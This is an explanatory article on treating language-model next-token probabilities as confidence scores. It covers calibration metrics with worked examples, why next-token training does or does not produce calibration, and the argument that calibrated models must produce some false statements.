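# Language Model Probabilities as Confidence: Calibration on Questions and Failure Outside the Training Distribution

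## Next-token probabilities, confidence and how calibration is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. When the text is a question, researchers and programmers often treat the probability of an answer as a degree of confidence. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the letter B on a four-option multiple-choice question, this would naturally be read as a 95% chance that B is right.

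When a language model gives the answer "B" a probability of 0.95, that number is the model's probability that "B" comes next in the text. It sometimes also matches the chance that "B" is correct, but only testing can show whether answers with a probability of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. The result depends on the model, the questions and how they are asked. Researchers have found close agreement between probability and accuracy for some models in some formats, and large gaps for many others.

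### Tokens, the softmax and the probability of an answer

The units a model works with are tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. For each token $k$ in its vocabulary the model computes a number $z_k$, the logit, which can be positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into next-token probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

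The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. If B has a logit of 4, the other three letters have logits of 0, and all other tokens have negligible probability, then B gets a probability of $e^4/(e^4+3)$, or about 0.948. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities add up to 1 even for a question that makes no sense, because the softmax has no output for "none of this applies".

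Many answers run to more than one token. If $x$ is the question and the answer consists of the tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_T$, the answer probability is the product of the next-token probabilities:

$$P(a_1 \dots a_T \mid x) = P(a_1 \mid x) \times P(a_2 \mid x, a_1) \times \dots \times P(a_T \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1})$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give an answer probability of 0.684. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a long product becomes too small to store accurately. The three log-probabilities are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.051, and their sum, −0.380, is the natural logarithm of 0.684. A log-probability close to 0 means the token is likely, and −0.69 means its probability is about 0.5.

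The product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability of one exact string. It shrinks as the answer gets longer, and "Washington" and "George Washington" have separate probabilities even though either would be an acceptable answer. Multiple-choice questions with lettered options avoid both problems, which is one reason so much of the research uses them.

A confidence score is any number between 0 and 1 offered as the chance that a particular answer is correct. Token confidence is a confidence score computed from next-token probabilities. Other kinds include verbalized confidence, a number that the model writes in its reply, and P(True), the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that token probabilities exist by construction, whereas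 the other signals need eliciting or interpreting.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence in one answer from uncertainty over all the possible answers. Two models might both give 0.4 to option B, with one putting the remaining 0.6 on option C and the other giving 0.2 to each of A, C and D. Both are equally confident in B, but the second model's probability is more spread out. The usual measure of that spread is entropy, the probability-weighted average of $-\log p$ over the answers, which is 0.67 for the first model and 1.33 for the second (with natural logarithms).

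A model can spread its probability over many answers even when it is able to answer the question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, estimated entropy from 200 sampled answers per question. On programming problems, larger models produced many different programs that all worked, and the researchers concluded that entropy was not a robust sign of whether a model could answer.

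How a model was trained also matters. A base model has only been trained to predict the next token of a large body of text. A post-trained model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions, satisfy human raters or earn rewards for good results. This further training changes the logits and therefore every number computed from them. The assistants that most people use are post-trained, but Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models, and cautioned that models fine-tuned for a specific purpose would not be so well calibrated.

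### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if, of the answers given confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 answers at 0.8, about 80 should be right.

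Calibration is a property of a set of answers. Answer B from the opening case will be right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.95 was the wrong confidence to give it. Calibration also depends on which answers are in the set. In an example from *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024), a model gives four answers a confidence of 0.8 each, while their true chances of being right are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average is 0.8, so the score is perfectly calibrated over the four. But if the first two questions are about one topic and the last two about another, 0.8 is too high for someone who asks only about the first topic, where answers are right 65% of the time, and too low for someone who asks only about the second, where they are right 95% of the time.

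To check calibration, researchers mark each answer right or wrong, group the answers into bins by confidence, and plot the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. On this plot, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated score gives points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write down its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 across three question sets. When the model wrote 95, the number it used most, 85% of its answers were right, which gives a point below the diagonal. Because this confidence was verbalized, the result does not show how accurate answers with a token probability of 0.95 would have been.

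Guo and colleagues note that a reliability diagram does not show how many answers each point represents. A point far from the diagonal may represent half the data or only a handful of answers.

### Three numbers from one hundred answers

Several measures condense the comparison into one number. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its confidence takes only three values.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
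|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence within the bin. The last column of the table adds up to an ECE of 0.115, which means that confidence differs from accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on average. ECE does not show the direction of the error. The model is overconfident at 0.95 and 0.70 and slightly underconfident at 0.40. The gap at 0.40 is weak evidence of underconfidence, since it would vanish with eight right answers instead of nine.

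The Brier score skips the bins and works answer by answer. With $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the mean squared difference:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The example scores 0.216, and the ten wrong answers with 0.95 confidence contribute more than two fifths of that, at about 0.90 each before averaging. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that if an answer's true chance of being right is $q$, the expected score is lowest when the stated confidence is exactly $q$.

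AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, meaning how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

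Here $s^+$ is the score of the right answer and $s^-$ that of the wrong one. A coin flip would get 0.5, and 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one. The example has 67 right and 33 wrong answers, which make 2,211 pairs. The bet wins 1,118 of them and ties on 715, for an AUROC of 0.667. (The resemblance to the overall accuracy of 0.67 is a coincidence.)

### Good calibration without good ranking, and the reverse

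If every score in the example is replaced with 0.67, the overall accuracy, all 100 answers fall in one bin, their confidence equals their accuracy, and ECE is zero. But the scores can no longer separate correct answers from incorrect ones, since every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) and *JUCAL* (2026) both warn of this case, the second using the example of a classifier that ignores its input. The Brier score, for which lower is better, gets slightly worse, rising from 0.216 to 0.221, even though the constant score is perfectly calibrated and the original scores were not.

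Nearly constant scores can occur in practice. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long-form scientific questions, describes confidence scores that collapse into a narrow range. If that range is near the model's average accuracy, ECE is low even though no threshold on the score would separate good answers from bad ones.

Confidences can also be in the right order but poorly calibrated. If the three groups in the table had confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, their order would still be right and AUROC would stay at 0.667, but every confidence would be too high and ECE would rise to 0.29. Even an AUROC of 1 does not guarantee good calibration. A model that gave 0.99 to every right answer and 0.90 to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1, although none of the answers it scored at 0.90 would be right.

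Real models often resemble this second case. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) examined the highest option probability from 14 models fine-tuned for chat. These probabilities were consistently miscalibrated, but in the models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities. The more accurate a model was, the better its probabilities predicted which answers were right, but accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same combination of strong discrimination and high ECE in newer models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. Base models can show it too. When Kadavath and colleagues asked for P(True) without first giving worked examples, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones well but were poorly calibrated.

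Inflated confidence scores are easier to fix than scores that rank answers badly. Recalibration can lower inflated scores using a mapping fitted on answers already marked right or wrong, but a mapping that always increases with the original score leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Why ECE values from different papers may not match

Researchers compute ECE in several ways. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) notes that the original definition did not specify how to form the bins or how to handle more than two possible answers. Guo and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. The choice matters because confidence scores tend to cluster near 1, so one or two equal-width bins can hold most of the data.

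Dai and Wang measured how much the choice of bins changes ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. For the same GPT-5.2 answers and written confidences, ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, it was 0.115 and 0.078. GPT-5.2 is better calibrated under either method. But if one paper had reported GPT-5.2 with equal-width bins and another had reported Llama 4 Maverick with equal-count bins, Llama would have appeared better calibrated, at 0.078 to 0.082. Written confidences are probably an extreme case of this sensitivity to binning, because models so often write 90, 95 and 100. For every model in the main comparison, three values make up over 78% of the replies.

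Using too few bins can make ECE too low, and using too many can make it too high. With few bins, overconfident and underconfident answers fall in the same bin and cancel out. In the worked example, putting all 100 answers in a single bin lowers ECE from 0.115 to 0.095, because the underconfidence at 0.40 offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. With many bins, each holds few answers, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. ECE averages the absolute sizes of these gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high ECE. If such a model has ten answers in a bin at 0.70, it gets exactly seven right only about a quarter of the time, and the average gap is about 0.11.

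*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) studied the problem with data simulated from image classifiers. The number of bins that gave the least bias depended on the sample size, and equal-count bins were generally less biased than equal-width ones. Newer measures do without bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) compares each prediction with those whose confidence is nearest to it, and *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports both ordinary ECE and a version that replaces the bins with a smooth weighted average.

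Papers also differ in whether they score the probabilities of all the answer options or only the highest. Suppose a question has four options, and the model's top option gets a probability of 0.95 but is right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.15. If the other three options share the remaining 0.05 equally and are right equally often, each has a confidence of about 0.017 and an accuracy of about 0.067, a gap of 0.05. The average gap over all four options is 0.075, half the gap for the top option alone. Kadavath and colleagues draw their calibration charts from all the options but compute ECE from only the top one, which they say makes their ECE larger.

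Someone who will act only on the model's answer cares about the calibration of the top option, while a physician, in an example from Nixon and colleagues, may also care about the second or third most likely disease. In their tests on image classifiers, the best recalibration method depended heavily on the calibration measure. A difference of a few hundredths between two papers' calibration figures therefore means little unless both used the same bins, options and questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public technical reports for nine recent large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

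### What people use the scores for, and when the questions change

A confidence score is useful when the system acts differently at low confidence. It can abstain, look the answer up in a search engine or database, or pass the question to a person. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds two more options from the literature, which are asking the user for more information and handing the question from a small model to a larger one.

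For some of these uses, it is enough that the probabilities rank answers well. Plaut and colleagues improved results by letting models abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold, which was chosen using a small amount of labeled data. This method doesn't require treating the probabilities as literal chances of being correct.

Other uses depend on the values of the confidence scores. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four, and abstaining earns zero. Answering is then better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 0.8. A user who trusts the confidence scores in the worked example will answer the 50 questions at 0.95 and expect to gain 0.75 points on each. Since only 80% of those answers are right, the actual average gain is zero.

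That user could correct the mistake after seeing the marked answers, as long as later questions were like the first hundred. A distribution shift is a difference between the questions on which someone trained or checked a score and the questions on which it is used. Yang and colleagues write it as $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$, where the symbols are the data distributions in training and in use. Questions from the new distribution are called out of distribution. Sometimes only the questions change, as when someone checks a score on trivia and then uses it on legal problems. The right answers can also change while the questions stay the same. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking a model trained before 2023 which team Lionel Messi plays for. The model may put more probability on Paris Saint-Germain than on Inter Miami, the club he has since joined, because he played for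 Paris Saint-Germain when people wrote the training text.

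## What next-token training makes the probabilities mean

To train a base model, a program compares each of its next-token predictions with the token that actually follows in existing text. The penalty for each prediction is the log loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.105 nats when $p$ is 0.9, 0.693 when $p$ is 0.5 and 4.605 when $p$ is 0.01. The program then adjusts the network in small steps to lower the average penalty over a very large body of text.

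### Why log loss favors accurate probabilities

Suppose a certain token follows a certain kind of context 60% of the time. The table gives the average loss for four possible predictions, with all other tokens treated as a single alternative.

| Probability given to the token | Loss when it follows | Loss when it doesn't | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.673 |
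| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.696 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.984 |

The average loss is lowest when the prediction is 0.6. Raising it to 0.7 lowers the loss by 0.154 nats when the token follows but raises it by 0.288 when it doesn't, and on average the loss goes up. In general, if the token follows with frequency $f$ and the model predicts $p$, the average loss is $-f\log p-(1-f)\log(1-p)$, which has its minimum at $p=f$. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

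Individual training steps also move the prediction, on average, toward the token's actual frequency. The slope of the loss with respect to the token's logit is $p-1$ when the token follows and $p$ when it doesn't, where $p$ is the predicted probability. If the token follows 60% of the time and the model predicts 0.7, the average slope is $0.6\times(-0.3)+0.4\times 0.7=0.10$. A positive slope means that a lower logit would reduce the loss, so training lowers it. At a prediction of 0.6, the average slope is zero.

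For a whole vocabulary, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the loss into two parts:

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_x\,H(p_x) + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q_x)$$

Here $p_x$ is the true distribution of next tokens after the context $x$, and $q_x$ is the model's. The entropy $H(p_x)$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people can continue the same text in different ways. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting $q_x$ instead of $p_x$, and it is zero only if the two are equal. In the example above, the entropy is 0.673 nats, and predicting 0.7 adds 0.023 nats.

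No real model brings the divergence to zero, but calibration requires much less than that. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce the loss, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training should not leave such easy improvements unmade. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) makes the idea precise for yes-or-no predictions. It defines a "post-processing gap", which is how much the loss would fall if each prediction were adjusted by a smooth function of itself. This gap bounds the calibration error from above and below, so a model that no such adjustment can improve must be close to calibrated. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that the result covers a different architecture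 and notion of calibration from those that matter for language models.

The argument is limited to averages over many contexts, and a model can be right on average while being wrong about each context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency in the language. This model is fully calibrated but nearly useless. The argument also applies only to text like the training text, since training does not correct predictions for contexts that never come up. Finally, it assumes that the network can learn the correction. If nothing inside the network distinguishes the cases it gets wrong, it cannot lower its confidence in just those cases.

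### Token-level calibration on human text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how close real models come to this ideal. They took 96 passages of English prose from an August 2026 web crawl, recent enough to limit overlap with the models' training data. They compared the probability each model assigned to its most likely next token with how often that token came next. They tested ten models from Pythia, a family of open research models, and thirteen base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Each model made about 90,000 predictions. ECE, computed with 15 equal-width bins, ranged from 0.44 to 1.64 percentage points. The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), had an ECE 0.76 points lower than the smallest, with 0.5 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model already showed nearly all of that improvement.

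They also tested whether training had left easy gains by trying to improve the probabilities afterwards. For 45 base models, they fitted corrections on some of the passages and scored them on others. The corrections took only the model's own predictions as input. A two-parameter correction to the top token's probability lowered the log loss by at most 0.044%, and for one model raised it slightly. Corrections to the full distribution lowered it more, but always by less than 0.34%.

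The gains are a lower bound on the calibration error, because a more flexible correction might have found more to fix. The better results from full-distribution corrections suggest that part of the error lies in the probabilities of less likely tokens, which top-token ECE ignores. The test passages were also ordinary web prose, much like the models' training data. Within these limits, the theory holds up well. When a base model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the next token of a web page, that token comes next very nearly 70% of the time.

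### Drift in long generated passages

In these tests, the text before each predicted token was always written by humans. When a model writes a passage, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next, so the context can gradually become unlike anything in the training text.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared a model's average log loss on human text with the average entropy of its predictions while it generated its own text. For a calibrated model the two should match, since its uncertainty about the next word would be as large as its actual loss. They reported both as perplexities, which are exponentials of the averages and can be read as the number of equally plausible next words. For OpenAI's GPT-2, perplexity was 23.7 on human text but 61.2 on the model's own text, a rise from 3.17 to 4.11 nats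 per word. Perplexity also rose in the other three models they tested, and the smallest increase was from 28.1 to 34.7.

They also proved that a small error at each step guarantees little about a model's entropy over a long passage. If a model's loss exceeds the minimum by an average of $\varepsilon$ nats per word, then over a passage of $T$ words its entropy per word can differ from its log loss by up to roughly $\sqrt{2\varepsilon T}\,\log M$, where $M$ is the size of the vocabulary. The bound is ten times larger for a passage a hundred times as long. It describes the worst case and doesn't predict what a typical model will do.

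Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the comparison on 19 newer base models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The log loss stayed level or fell slightly along the human texts, while the entropy kept rising along the generated ones. On prose, size made almost no difference in the older families among them, Llama 2 and Pythia, and a tenfold increase in size reduced the calibration error by only about a quarter in the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The same increase cut the newer families' error on code by more than half.

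Cao and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes generates a token it has rarely seen and then has little experience of how to continue. In a simplified version of this explanation, the text goes wrong after any token that appeared exactly once in training. The chance of generating such a token scales as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $\alpha$ describes how quickly tokens become rarer down the frequency ranking. For the two prose datasets, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely reduces this chance. For code, $\alpha$ is 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3. These predictions roughly match the measured trends, although Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are not many.

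Developers usually control the drift by lowering the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the most likely tokens. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature reduces the entropy but raises the log loss on human text, and that training models to follow instructions does the same. Both Cao's group and Braverman's describe methods that would in theory correct the entropy without raising the loss, but neither is practical. Braverman and colleagues' exact method requires a sum over every possible passage.

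The drift should affect confidence in an answer most when the answer follows a long stretch of generated text. A one-letter answer to a question that a person wrote has no generated text before it, so the drift cannot build up.

### Popular errors and unmentioned facts

A language model that predicts text perfectly can still give false answers a high probability. Suppose 70% of the passages that address a question repeat a myth and the other 30% give the right answer. A perfect model of those passages gives the myth a probability of 0.7, which is correct as a prediction of text but favors the false answer when used as a confidence score. Training on log loss will not correct this, because lowering the myth's probability to 0.1 would raise the average loss on these passages from 0.61 to 1.64 nats.

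Such probabilities could still be calibrated over many questions, but only if, for example, answers that make up 70% of the relevant text were right 70% of the time. That may be roughly true for some subjects, but next-token training does nothing to make it true.

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate the problem using beliefs about the Earth's shape. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 10% said that the Earth is flat and another 10% were unsure. A model that reproduced these proportions would tell about one user in ten, without qualification, that the Earth is flat. The training text is also not a representative sample of people's beliefs, because some people write far more than others.

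Training text can also mislead a model when every sentence in it is true. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, probably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow, which everyone expects, but do mention when one is green. Researchers call this reporting bias. A model trained on such sentences could be perfectly calibrated about which color word comes next in a sentence about bananas and still be wrong about what color bananas usually are.

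When a text records the facts accurately, the probability that a statement comes next is also the probability that it is true. For example, if a model cannot predict whether a quiz book's answer key will list B or C, it lowers its loss by giving each letter a probability equal to how often that letter is correct in similar cases. This may be why researchers have most often found base models to be well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions preceded by a few solved examples.

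### Three different jobs for one probability

Wagner and Abend argue that much of the confusion comes from using the same probabilities for three different tasks. Their example is a biased coin. To put numbers on it, suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but 80% of the training sentences that report a toss mention heads, because people like to write "heads".

| Task | What the user wants | Ideal probability for "heads" |
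|---|---|---|
| Estimating the distribution of text | A natural continuation of "The coin landed on" | 0.8 |
| Giving the best response | A single guess about a toss nobody has seen | 1 |
| Estimating the chance of an event | How likely the coin is to land heads | 0.6 |

The second row maximizes accuracy, even though the coin doesn't always land heads. A model that always guesses heads is right 60% of the time, while one that guesses heads 60% of the time and tails 40% of the time is right in only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of cases. To maximize accuracy, the model should therefore put all its probability on the likelier side instead of giving the word "heads" a probability of 0.6.

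Pretraining on a large body of text trains a model for the first task. Later training on model answers and rewards trains it for the second, because the rewards go to individual responses, and the total reward is highest when the model always gives the response with the highest reward. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which preserves some of the original spread of probabilities. Neither kind of training directly targets the third task, which is the one people have in mind when they read a probability as a confidence score.

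Wagner and Abend conclude that we should expect instruction-tuned models to be overconfident, and they call it a "category error" to measure this as a calibration failure. Their argument explains the direction of the error well. But if post-training had moved all the probability to the best guess, the probabilities would not help distinguish good guesses from bad ones. Plaut and colleagues found that the chat models they tested still tended to have lower probabilities on their wrong answers, so these models' probabilities seem to lie somewhere between those the first task and the second would produce.

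In a test similar to the coin example, Toney and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts with known odds, such as rolling a six-sided die, sometimes stating that the die was fair. Both models always answered with a possible outcome, but their token probabilities consistently diverged from the true odds. Because both models are post-trained, the experiment cannot show how much of the divergence comes from patterns in the training text and how much from training for good responses.

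### One answer, many wordings

Sometimes the text favors the right answer, but the probability is split among several ways of writing it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and illustrated it with a question from a common-sense test. A person wants to submerge himself in water and can use a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. The right answer is the whirlpool bath, but a model that scores each option by its probability as a continuation also gives probability to strings that aren't options, and "Bathtub" is a much more common way to end the sentence. The probability given to "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath", which can then score below "Puddle". They report the same effect in GPT-3, which picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" when the first option is written "U.S.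 of A."

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an answer's probability depends almost entirely on its wording. The question was about a man who had practiced for months for his driving test, and the correct answer, "devoted", got a probability of 0.04. Replacing it with "dedicated" raised the probability to 0.94. Two other paraphrases, "commitment" and "dedication", got 0.11 and 0.39. The four figures add up to more than 1, so they can't belong to a single distribution. Each probably comes from a separate comparison with the other options. Even so, someone who read 0.04 as the model's confidence that the man was devoted would reach almost the opposite conclusion from someone who read 0.94 that way.

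To correct for how common a wording is, Holtzman and colleagues divide the probability of an answer given the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase like "whirlpool bath" has a low probability in both places, so the ratio measures how much the question raises it. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. On the easier questions of ARC, another science test, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. The ratio is useful for choosing an answer, but it can exceed 1, so it is not a probability that the answer is right.

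*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) calculates the most probability that the listed options could be losing to other wordings, which is 1 minus the sum of the options' probabilities. In the paper's example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, so the choice would stay the same. The confidence could still change, because if the 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "whirlpool bath", the model's probability for that answer would be 0.65 rather than 0.55.

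They found that listing the options in the prompt and adding one or two solved examples reduces the probability that falls outside those options. For instruction-tuned models with two examples, other wordings of the answers could have changed the choice in at most 5% of cases on any of three datasets. This did not always improve accuracy. For two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, accuracy fell substantially when the prompt listed the options, even though more of the probability went to them. A high total probability on the listed options therefore shows that the model has picked up the format, but doesn't show whether its answer is right.

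### Longer answers

An answer's probability also depends on its length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer gets $0.9^5\approx 0.59$ and a twenty-token answer gets about 0.12. These lower values are correct for the exact wording, since a longer text has more places where a different token could have appeared. But many of the alternatives would have been equally good answers. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer to the question "What is the capital of France?", and the sentence has a lower probability only because the model could have phrased it differently.

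The effect also distorts comparisons between answers. Jiang and colleagues note that models trained to maximize the probability of text tend to give short outputs higher probability. Researchers often compensate by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens. This removes the penalty for length, but the result is no longer the probability of the answer. The average also weights all tokens equally, so in a sentence about the capital of France, uncertainty between "is" and "would be" counts as much as uncertainty between "Paris" and "Lyon".

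### Asking for the number, or grouping the answers

Wagner and Abend propose avoiding these problems by having the model write the probability in its answer. They call this second-order prediction and argue that it is the theoretically sound way to get an event's probability from a language model, unless a separate estimator is trained to do so. The abstract of *Position* on the International Conference on Machine Learning website is more categorical, calling it "the only theoretically sound method".

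The coin illustrates the case for it. If the user asks which side will come up, the most accurate reply is "heads", so a model that puts all its probability on its best response should give "heads" a token probability of 1. If the user asks how likely heads is, the most accurate reply is "60%", so the same model should state the right probability. That number also refers to the event itself, so it doesn't depend on how many other ways there are to write "heads".

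This shows that the request is the right one, but not that the reply will be accurate. A written "90%" is text too, and in a base model its probability reflects how often people write "90%" in similar contexts. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though they cite a study that found them better than estimates from token probabilities. They attribute the errors to the model's limited knowledge and reasoning, which better training could improve. Training could, for example, score the stated numbers against actual outcomes. Without something like that, nothing ties the number to the model's accuracy. GPT-5.2's written scores are overconfident, which shows that the errors persist in fairly recent models.

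The word "only" is also too strong. When the text that follows a question is a record of correct answers, as in the quiz book, training pushes a base model's token probabilities toward the chance of being right, even if nobody asks the model for a number. Wagner and Abend allow for something close to this when they say that text consisting of faithful reports can give the right probabilities. They consider such text rare, which is fair for the web as a whole, but questions printed with their answers are common enough for the exception to matter.

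Another reply is to count strings that mean the same thing as one answer. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers to the same question and use a second language model to reduce each one to a short standard form, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are grouped together. The confidence score is the share of samples in the largest group. Across four sets of questions, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated on this measure, and Nakkiran and colleagues use a theorem to connect this result to log loss. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated, as one would expect from Wagner and Abend's argument.

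Grouping answers by meaning corrects for differences in wording, and for differences in length that come only from wording. Wagner and Abend object that grouping is hard to apply in general, because an answer such as "probably heads" only partly belongs with "heads", and a long reply may make a dozen separate claims. These difficulties matter for essays and advice, but much less for questions with short factual answers. Grouping also doesn't correct popular errors. If 70% of the samples repeat a myth in various words, the myth forms the largest group and gets a confidence of 0.7.

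### Why a calibrated text model still produces false statements

Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model must generate some false statements even if its training text contains no errors.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" defines calibration using arbitrary claims, whose truth can't be worked out from any rule. One example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. The paper calls such a claim a factoid, whether it is true or false. In a calibrated model, factoids that are each generated with probability $z$, in any wording, appear in real documents with an average frequency of $z$. The paper uses this definition because calibration on tokens is too easy to achieve. An old-fashioned model that looks only at the last two words is naturally calibrated on tokens, yet it mostly produces gibberish.

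The proof starts from facts missing from the training data. Suppose that 20% of new documents would state a fact that appears nowhere in the training set. A model that only repeated facts from its training set would give those facts a total probability of 1, although only 80% of new documents would state them, so it would be overconfident. To be calibrated, it has to leave about 20% for factoids it has never seen. It has no basis for separating the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. For each lunch that Alexa Wilkins ate, for example, there are countless false descriptions of what she had. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods.

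The share of missing facts is unknown, but there is a standard way to estimate it, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate. Take one document out of the training set at random. Its fact is absent from the remaining documents only if it appeared exactly once. The share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once, written $\widehat{MF}$, is therefore a good estimate of how often a new document will contain an unseen fact. In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

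$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. With a million documents, a million possible falsehoods for every fact, 20% of documents containing a fact that appears only once, and perfect calibration, at least 19% of what the model generates would be false.

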